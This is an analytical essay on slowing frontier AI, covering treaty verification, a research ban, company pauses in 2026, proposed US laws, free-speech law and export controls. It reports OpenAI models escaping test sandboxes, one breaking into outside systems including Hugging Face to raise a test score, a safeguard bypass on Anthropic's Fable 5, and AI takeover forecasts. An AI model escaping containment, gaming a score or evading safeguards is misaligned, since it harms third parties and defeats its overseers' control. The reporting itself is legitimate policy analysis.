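AI research can be easier to hide than a nuclear reactor because a researcher may need only a few computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to detect or prevent forbidden work. Methods aimed at secret projects include rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and sting operations. Known AI companies might have to accept resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers and automated review of their code. Inspectors could also check what monitored chips were running.

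The main difficulty is that some AI research needs few chips. A 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which Scher cites, examined the new methods used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of the methods with less than eight H100 chips' worth of computing power. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. The draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that many, 16 H100s, without monitoring, so inspectors could not rely on tracking chips to catch this kind of research and would have to watch the researchers.

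However, many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at large scale. Developers who wanted to test a new method properly would need far more chips, which would make them easier to notice. Limits on chips would probably also slow the discovery of better methods, so the threefold yearly improvement might not continue under a halt.

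A ban would also require monitoring few people because, by Scher's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands matter to frontier research. Most people and companies obey the law, and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher estimates that a ban would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and dependent on credible enforcement.

If progress were proportional to effort, the hundredfold fall in the number of operations needed would take about 42 years at 10% of current effort and about 420 years at 1%, instead of 4.2 years. This calculation probably overstates the ban's effect, since a small number of able researchers can often find the most valuable improvements first. But even a much smaller slowdown would give governments years to adjust their limits.

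The estimate is less reliable if AI systems do the research. The threat of prison deters people, but anyone willing to take the risk can keep a capable model running on hidden chips and make copies of it. AI already contributes to this research. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase.

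Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A secret project needs both chips and skilled people, one of whom might report it, but once AI can do most of the research, the project may need only chips. A treaty would be easier to verify if governments adopted it before then.

### Secrecy for AI methods

Secrecy requires much less cooperation than a treaty, and companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons. If the leading laboratories neither published nor leaked their methods, other groups would have to rely on open-source knowledge, which Scher estimates is perhaps several months behind. But an algorithmic secret is often small enough for an engineer to remember and take to another job. Model weights, the numbers set by training, are easier to guard because they form a large file. Even so, Scher doubts that corporate security would stop a well-resourced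 state from stealing them.

As with fission, keeping a method secret would delay a rival only if the rival needed it and could not soon find it independently. Secrecy would not slow the leading companies, and might increase their lead. It would also keep outside researchers from checking whether the method was dangerous. Secrecy would be a poor substitute for a halt, but it could support one by making hidden projects harder to start.

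### The argument for a halt and the objections

Scher and colleagues' argument can be put in four premises:

1. Superintelligence built with anything like current methods has a substantial chance of causing human extinction.
2. Researchers are not on course to remove this danger before someone builds it.
3. A worldwide halt would give them the time they need.
4. The halt would do less harm than the danger it avoids.

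The evidence for the first premise is mostly expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in November 2026 that AIs might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

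Most of the researchers surveyed did not put the chance as high as 10%, and there are no past cases to check any of these numbers against. Ibrahim (2026), in *Half the public wants to pause AI*, sees little reason to think that an AI apocalypse is imminent. She also asks why governments should be able to measure the risk if AI companies struggle to do so. This is a good objection to rules that require officials to judge how dangerous each model is, but it is weaker against a fixed limit on training, which inspectors can apply without measuring the risk. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already take strict precautions against far smaller risks, for instance in the nuclear industry, so a 10% chance of extinction should be more than enough to justify them.

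Amodei accepts that the danger is serious but says developers can make it "very small" by making the right choices. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, answers that this would take many years of slower progress. He and Amodei disagree more about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe than about whether it is dangerous.

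Opponents of a halt challenge the second and third premises by arguing that safety research needs capable models. Researchers learn how models fail by studying them, and AI systems may soon do much of the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues think it would be reckless to depend on AI systems for this research, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and those strong enough might be too dangerous to trust.

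The draft would leave researchers plenty to study, since existing models would remain available and nobody understands them well. But Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest problems to appear only in much more capable models. If so, a halt would delay some of the evidence people would need to end it. The mirror-life moratorium has the same problem. Some alignment methods, such as training on human feedback, also make models more useful, so Article VIII might restrict the research it is meant to make time for.

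The most common objection to the third premise is that a foreign rival would carry on. Amodei says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Scher and colleagues agree that one country stopping alone would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, companies elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want every country to join, with sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures against any that refuse.

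Lifland proposes that the United States pause first to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, American companies would resume development, but only as fast as they had to. This would risk some of the American lead, though a few months' lead is worth little if it takes many years to make superintelligence safe. The plan depends on Chinese leaders believing the danger is real. If they do not, they could use the pause to catch up.

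### Who would hold power under a halt

Any defense of the fourth premise has to account for the benefits people would lose, such as new medicines, and the powers governments would gain. Under the draft, two governments, one of them a one-party state, would at first decide what AI research the whole world could do. Companies could keep selling models larger than the limit, but nobody could train a new one to compete. That would protect the companies already in the lead, even if that is not the intent.

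Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the system, but argue that the present course is worse. They think that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold more power than anyone in history. This reply applies only if the builders could control it, and the main argument for a halt is that they could not. It is therefore most useful against people who think alignment will be easy.

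Researchers would also lose much of their privacy. The draft would let officials interview people who had worked on restricted subjects and track their jobs. Scher's list includes lie detectors and bans on personal devices at work, and he warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Some of the most promising methods are less intrusive. Relying on whistleblowers requires no general surveillance, and software could review code and alert a person only when it found something suspicious.

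Defenders of the research ban can say that it would prevent wider surveillance later. If better methods made home computers dangerous, officials would have to watch nearly everyone, rather than the tens of thousands of specialists they would have to watch now. But this argument fails if the ban merely slows progress, because governments might then monitor the researchers first and everyone else afterwards.

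### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to make slowing AI possible. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted technical and legal tools to control the pace of AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists criticisms of the letter, including that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

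AI companies are usually said to face a prisoner's dilemma, as in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but gains by racing whatever the others do. This explains why companies want a rule that binds everyone, but it doesn't excuse them from short delays that wouldn't put them far behind.

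OpenAI made two such delays, both after its models had escaped their test environments. In the first case, a model trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability. According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

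The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September an agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for others. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

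The September pause had a definite condition for resuming, which many of the biologists' pauses lacked. But OpenAI set the condition and decided when it was met. The pause also dealt with how to contain the models and left open whether the company should build more capable ones.

In early September Anthropic announced temporary changes to its own pace. Writing in Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step but said the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". On 12 September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already publicly opposed the idea, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

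On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay: Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose nearly 16% that day, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to do the company much harm.

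Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants a law that would require every company to wait 60 to 90 days at first. The delays are meant to keep AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can follow.

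### How much time the delays buy

Forecasters have estimated what these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| A 14-day waiting period throughout | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work | Lifland |
| A 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two stages | Lifland |
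| A 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until AI begins to improve itself very rapidly | Larsen and Dean |

The first figure is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods while the training run waits, and use them when it begins. A six-week delay can therefore hurt Anthropic commercially and still barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the model indicates. The estimate also measures only time, whereas Anthropic delayed mainly to improve security and alignment before training.

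Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model, but in the 60-day case it is only about twice as long because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good.

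Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check. Companies would then shift most of the computing power they use for AI development from making models more capable to other purposes, such as safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean think this might gain a year, which would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to arrange something more lasting.

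All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The project also favours a much longer delay, and in July it proposed postponing superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The ranking is more credible than the exact numbers, because slowing research would plausibly gain more time than postponing a single training run.

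Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each of the n words or word fragments that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they could understand and monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but would be easy to cheat. For example, a company could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, and so meet the limit, but could still be extremely capable. Pachocki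 himself acknowledged that such limits would miss progress made after pretraining.

### The antitrust suit and the bills in Congress

Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's appeal, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

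The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since companies may lawfully decide on the same course independently. Public statements of support are not strong evidence of an agreement, but the suit may discourage the detailed talks that a joint pause would need. A week before the suit, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. A legal limit would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

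Congress had passed no such limit by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, members had put forward three major proposals. All three would let states keep stricter laws and would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model, but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
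- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

Only the last proposal includes a power to limit the pace of progress. A rule that applies at release would do less, because a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one. The 18-month delay is long compared with Christiano's forecast, though a new agency would need some of that time to hire experts and write rules.

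### What the public thinks

In September 2026 the polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six Western countries for *Politico*. Respondents could either say that "AI is now good enough" and support pausing its advancement to reduce the risks, or favour continuing. Ibrahim reports that more people chose the pause in every country.

| Country | Favour a pause | Would accept falling behind other countries |
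|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 51% | 53% |
| Canada | 50% | 53% |
| France | 48% | 43% |
| United States | 48% | 43% |
| Spain | 47% | 42% |
| Germany | 45% | 45% |

The wording may have raised support for a pause. Someone satisfied with current chatbots could agree that AI is "good enough" without thinking about the medical discoveries a halt might delay. But the question about other countries included one of the main drawbacks, and 43% of Americans still said they would accept falling behind, while 37% said they would not.

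In the same poll, 78% of Americans said there was a risk that advanced AI could "destroy humanity", and only 7% said there was none. The 78% includes people who think the risk is tiny, so it does not measure how many expect a catastrophe or would support a ban. The main question also did not cover how long a pause should last or whether officials should monitor researchers. The poll therefore shows considerable support for slowing AI down, but gives little evidence of whether people would accept a treaty like MIRI's.

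## Whether free-speech law would permit restrictions on AI research

An American law to slow AI development would face a First Amendment challenge, and the outcome would depend on what the law restricted. It might bar people from publishing a paper, sharing the code that trains a model, releasing the model's weights, or training the model at all. A paper has the strongest claim to count as speech, and training probably has the weakest. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the text a language model produces is speech.

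In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the leading opinion concluded that a treaty cannot give the government powers that the Constitution denies it. The research ban in MIRI's draft treaty would therefore have to pass the same First Amendment tests in an American court as an ordinary statute.

In September 2025 Mark and Scher examined classifying AI research and requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model. They call both policies sound, and Scher helped write MIRI's draft treaty, so their warnings about legal weaknesses are more credible than their reassurances. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Mark's summary of the work for MIRI, presents it as a starting point for others.

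American courts apply different tests depending on how a law restricts speech.

| Restriction | What the government must show or provide | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| An order that blocks a publication | The publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Stopping a scientist from publishing a secret training method |
| A licence that people need before they speak | Clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a court, with the burden on the government to justify a refusal | Approval before a company releases a model |
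| A law aimed at particular content | A compelling interest, and a rule that restricts little more speech than it must | A rule that models must refuse to explain how to make bioweapons |
| A law that ignores content | An important interest, and a rule substantially related to it | A limit on the size of training runs, if training counts as expression |

### Research papers

Classifying a document does not by itself prevent its publication. The Pentagon Papers were classified, but the government still had to ask the courts to stop newspapers from printing them. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing a classification scheme against AI researchers would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. They found no clear precedent for allowing one because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. When a judge blocked *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen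 bomb in 1979, the weapon's destructive power was already known.

Some think the First Amendment protects academic research and probably protects commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. That distinction may not help a government much, because the commercial speech that courts protect less is mainly advertising, and a paper on a training method is not advertising just because a company paid its author.

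Punishing the author afterwards is also difficult. A trial can force officials to confirm the leaked secrets or reveal more, so they often deal with leaks through internal discipline instead. This works on employees who can lose a job or a security clearance, but not on independent researchers.

The government can get secrecy more easily by agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publication. Officials could ask AI researchers for the same promise in return for government work or access to secret information. Companies can go further, because the First Amendment restrains only governments. The leading laboratories could stop publishing their methods without violating it.

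### Training code

The courts in Bernstein's and Junger's cases treated source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning probably covers the algorithms that train and run AI models. People write these algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses.

Even so, courts have usually let governments regulate what software does. Mark and Scher cite cases in which judges upheld an indictment for exporting nuclear simulation software, a requirement that sellers of a trading program register with a regulator, and restrictions on files for making untraceable guns. Some judges doubted that the software was speech, while others assumed it might be but accepted the government's reasons for regulating it.

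These precedents are less useful for restricting a new training method. Under the test the court adopted in Junger, the government's interest must be unrelated to suppressing ideas. Officials could say they want to stop people from running the code to build a dangerous model. But they would also want to stop other researchers from learning from the code how to build such a model at lower cost, and a few hundred lines of code may explain the method as well as a paper does. If officials banned only the code, a competent reader could rewrite it from the paper, and banning the paper too would suppress the idea.

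### Model weights

Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than code because people do not use them to talk to each other. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, which are numbers, and even specialists can't tell what most of them do by reading them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against sending dangerous weights to others would regulate what the weights do, since they generally express nothing.

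Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion by comparing model weights with machine-readable object code. They rely partly on the withdrawn opinion in Bernstein's appeal, but that opinion did not settle whether object code is speech, so the comparison needs other support.

A file cannot lose free-speech protection merely because people cannot read it. Nobody can read the data on a film disc, yet a ban on selling films on disc would plainly restrict speech. A better argument against protecting model weights is that they hold no particular message, whereas a disc holds a particular work that somebody made to be shown. The same model can produce a sonnet, a tax return or a computer virus, depending on what the user asks.

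Opponents of restrictions draw the opposite conclusion from this flexibility. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that requested comments on open models, reported that some respondents argued that sharing weights deserved the protection some courts had given open-source software. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a claim to be "pure speech", so laws that restrict them should face the strictest test. The lawyer Preston Byrne treats the user of a language model as both speaker and listener, because the user's requests prompt everything the model writes.

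Courts have barely begun to consider whether the First Amendment protects the output of AI models. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech, writing that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that without protection the government could require particular outputs as well as forbid them. This is a serious objection to controls on a model's opinions, but a weaker one to a rule against releasing any model that can hack into banks, whatever opinions it expresses.

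The two kinds of rule can be hard to separate. Mark and Scher acknowledge that safety training can change how a model talks about unrelated subjects. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some of the models became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. A safety test that led developers to retrain a model could therefore unintentionally change the political views it expresses. According to an article in Lawfare, regulators will also be tempted to rewrite AI "constitutions", the documents in which companies set out the values they want a model to have. A government that did so would be choosing among viewpoints, which is the kind of speech regulation that courts tolerate least.

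### Creating a model

Training an AI model looks more like running a factory than like speaking. A limit of 10²⁴ operations, as in MIRI's draft, would apply whatever data the model was trained on. A court might decide that such a limit does not restrict speech, or uphold it under the less demanding test for content-neutral laws.

Someone could still claim a right to compute, as Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* calls it. Artists and writers now make work with AI, and a government can stifle expression by restricting the tools for it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But that tax fell almost entirely on the press, whereas a limit on huge training runs would leave artists free to use existing models and train smaller ones.

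A ban on small experiments would be harder to defend. Researchers can develop many training methods on a handful of chips, using models too small to be dangerous. The only reason to forbid such an experiment would be to stop people from learning from it, so the ban would be the kind Ram calls de facto censorship. MIRI's draft treats the limit on training and the ban on research as parts of one halt, but American courts might well uphold the limit and strike down much of the ban.

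In a June 2026 post, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, asked lawyers to look for cases that could establish the creation, distribution and use of frontier AI as "a form of protected expression". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the post at length in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Ball wanted to go beyond the slogan that code is speech, and thought it should matter a lot that the technology is a large *language* model. He conceded that winning such a case might prevent some useful regulation, such as detailed rules on alignment, but called this the bargain Americans had always made under the First Amendment. He expected that governments could still regulate AI companies, as distinct from their models.

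Ball was calling for lawsuits more than setting out a legal argument, and the word "language" alone will not be enough to win the case. A model trained on text can also operate a computer, and the government's reason for restricting it may be unrelated to the text it produces. Mowshowitz replied that if courts stopped the government from controlling how people use models, it would try to stop companies from training them. Under Ball's theory, courts would block that too, since he wants to protect creation as well as use. Mowshowitz expects officials to work around or ignore any ruling that broad.

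The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that helped bring Bernstein's case, made a narrower complaint that month. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. It discussed a brief the EFF had filed in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. A company can win such a case without showing that its models are speech, because its public criticism of the government is clearly speech.

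### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public days earlier. According to the newsletter *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, Amazon researchers then found a way around the model's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon told senior officials on a Thursday evening, and the order arrived the next evening.

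The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone (The Next Web, 2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the order as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one.

Officials used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in the legal basis:

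- The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to foreigners of every nationality. It did not identify any military intelligence use.
- Under the export rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it is a "release" of that technology. Someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the source code.
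- The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

The government's best answer is that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the responses. Anthropic has accused foreign companies of doing this. But the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless makes a broader case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That is a good reason for Congress to cover access to models explicitly,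 but it does not show that Congress has already done so.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond the export statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also claimed that the model counted as "informational materials", which Congress has barred presidents from restricting under a related sanctions law.

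Three days later the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic blocked the method of bypassing the safeguards and warned that the fix would also block some harmless requests. Recorded Future's *The Shift* notes that the reasons for the controls remained unclear.

The restriction lasted 18 days, too short for the courts to settle whether access to a model is an export or whether Americans who lost access had a free-speech claim. Those Americans could have cited a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda addressed to them, because the law burdened their right to receive it. A court may dismiss a case as moot once the government withdraws an order, as the appeals judges did in the case of *The Progressive*. Judges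 can make an exception for disputes that are too brief to litigate and likely to recur, which may include short emergency orders against AI models.

### Licensing and secret rules

Mark and Scher think a licence for releasing models would be much easier to defend than a ban on publishing research. A licensing system does not forbid release outright, and it can include the safeguards that the Supreme Court has required of film censors and other licensing officials since the 1960s. If a court decided that the licence did not depend on the content of speech, it might not require these safeguards.

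Some safety tests would examine content, such as whether a model gives instructions for making a bioweapon. Mark and Scher argue that these tests could survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for restrictions on speech. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without proving that an attack was imminent. The decision helps a government that fears future harm, but the justices stressed that the law restricted only work coordinated with the groups and that Americans could still say what they liked independently. A developer who posts a model's weights for anyone to download is not coordinating with terrorists, so *Holder* supports licensing based on such tests less directly than Mark and Scher suggest.

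In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, though he thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech. This would let regulators act before courts settle that question. If courts later hold that weights are speech, the system would be more likely to survive a challenge, and if they hold that weights are not speech, companies would still have had clear rules and prompt decisions. The licence would have to come before release because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

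The June order would have done badly by these standards. No published rule specified when Anthropic would lose the right to serve customers because of a flaw in its safeguards, and there was no deadline for officials to reconsider. The company had to satisfy the government that the models were safe enough, when the government should have had to justify the restriction.

Trump issued an executive order on AI in June. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) regards the system that the administration had by October as licensing in practice. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner could not establish which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already called the June controls "effectively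 a backdoor licensing regime" in a column that MEXC republished.

Secret rules defeat most of the purpose of procedural safeguards, because a company cannot tell whether it needs permission and a judge cannot easily check whether officials applied the same standard to the company's rivals. A government could publish which models the rules cover, what dangers it tests for and how long a decision takes. It would still have good reason to keep the exact test questions confidential, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass.

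The First Amendment can apply to the system even though it is informal. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of objectionable ones and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. If models are speech, unofficial pressure not to release one could be unconstitutional for the same reason. To challenge that pressure, a company would have to be willing to sue the officials whose approval it needs for its next model.

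Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why companies might fear favouritism. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided appeals court in Washington later sided with the Pentagon in a related case, finding that national security justified excluding Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Congress could not easily protect a licensing agency from political pressure, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that presidents may dismiss the heads of most regulatory agencies at will.

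Congress would have to create the system in any case. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher find no existing statute that would let an agency license frontier models or classify AI research. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) similarly concludes that the Court has left only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Even with a new statute, writing a major rule can involve 90 days of White House review, 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review, for a total of 240 days plus drafting time, though Congress could waive most of these steps.

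### Gradual harm and the demand for immediacy

The test for blocking a publication suits a single disclosure with quick effects, such as the sailing date of a troopship. A few AI publications might come close to that. Instructions for getting around a model's safeguards could help a criminal the same day, and the government could test them and show a judge what they do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated AI's destructive power, and they were right that courts would want such evidence. OpenAI's model has since broken into other companies' systems, so the government now has concrete evidence to cite about hacking, though not about human extinction.

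Ordinary research on better training methods would be harder to restrict, because a court considers one publication at a time. Suppose that 50 papers a year contribute equally to the threefold annual fall in the computing power a given model needs. Each paper then reduces it by about 2%, and no judge could find that a saving of that size would surely cause direct and immediate damage to the country. Together, however, such papers might make a limit on training useless within a few years.

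A government could ask judges to measure "immediate" by the time left to prevent a harm instead of the time until it happens. A catastrophe ten years away could then justify censorship today if blocking publication were the last chance to prevent it. The argument has some force, since a warning is useful only while people can still act on it. But every publication is irreversible, so irreversibility alone would not be enough, and judges would also need proof that no later safeguard would work.

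After an AI paper is published, a government can usually still guard against misuse by controlling chips, limiting training runs and licensing model releases, all of which restrict speech less than censorship does. A judge would reasonably expect the government to try those measures first. The case for censoring research becomes strong only if better methods let people build dangerous models on ordinary computers, but by the time the government could prove that in court, the methods would already be published.

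## How far the nuclear arguments apply to AI

Many plans for governing AI borrow from nuclear history, for example by proposing an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency or a government program like the Manhattan Project. To see what researchers had learned from the comparison, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports, then checked their reference lists. She kept the 43 works that dealt mainly with AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. They cover early attempts to control a new technology, rivalry between states, international agreements, and safety rules within a single country.

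Critics object that the two technologies differ too much. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than a reactor, private companies lead AI development, and experts still disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that much of the work she reviewed doesn't depend on the technologies being alike. Some researchers borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction to describe rival states deterring each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Others look for mistakes to avoid, such as those behind the failed Baruch Plan, or cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to get bold proposals considered now.

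This is a good answer to people who would ignore nuclear history altogether. But Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely, so the 43 she included were probably written mostly by people who found the history useful. Also, a warning from the 1940s applies to AI only if the conditions behind it still hold, and they hold better for some arguments than for others.

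### Whether one refusal would break a pact

In 1939 Joliot could end the physicists' secrecy by publishing one paper. A pact among today's leading AI companies would need few members. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies know who their rivals are, whereas Joliot wrongly believed many laboratories were about to make the same measurement he had.

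A pause would be difficult to secure because many companies are close behind the three leaders. Gul names seven American and 15 Chinese companies that build their own models. If each had an independent 10% chance of refusing to pause, the chance of at least one refusal would be 27% among the three leaders and 90% among all 22. The real chances are not independent, since the Chinese government could order all the Chinese companies to comply or encourage them all to refuse.

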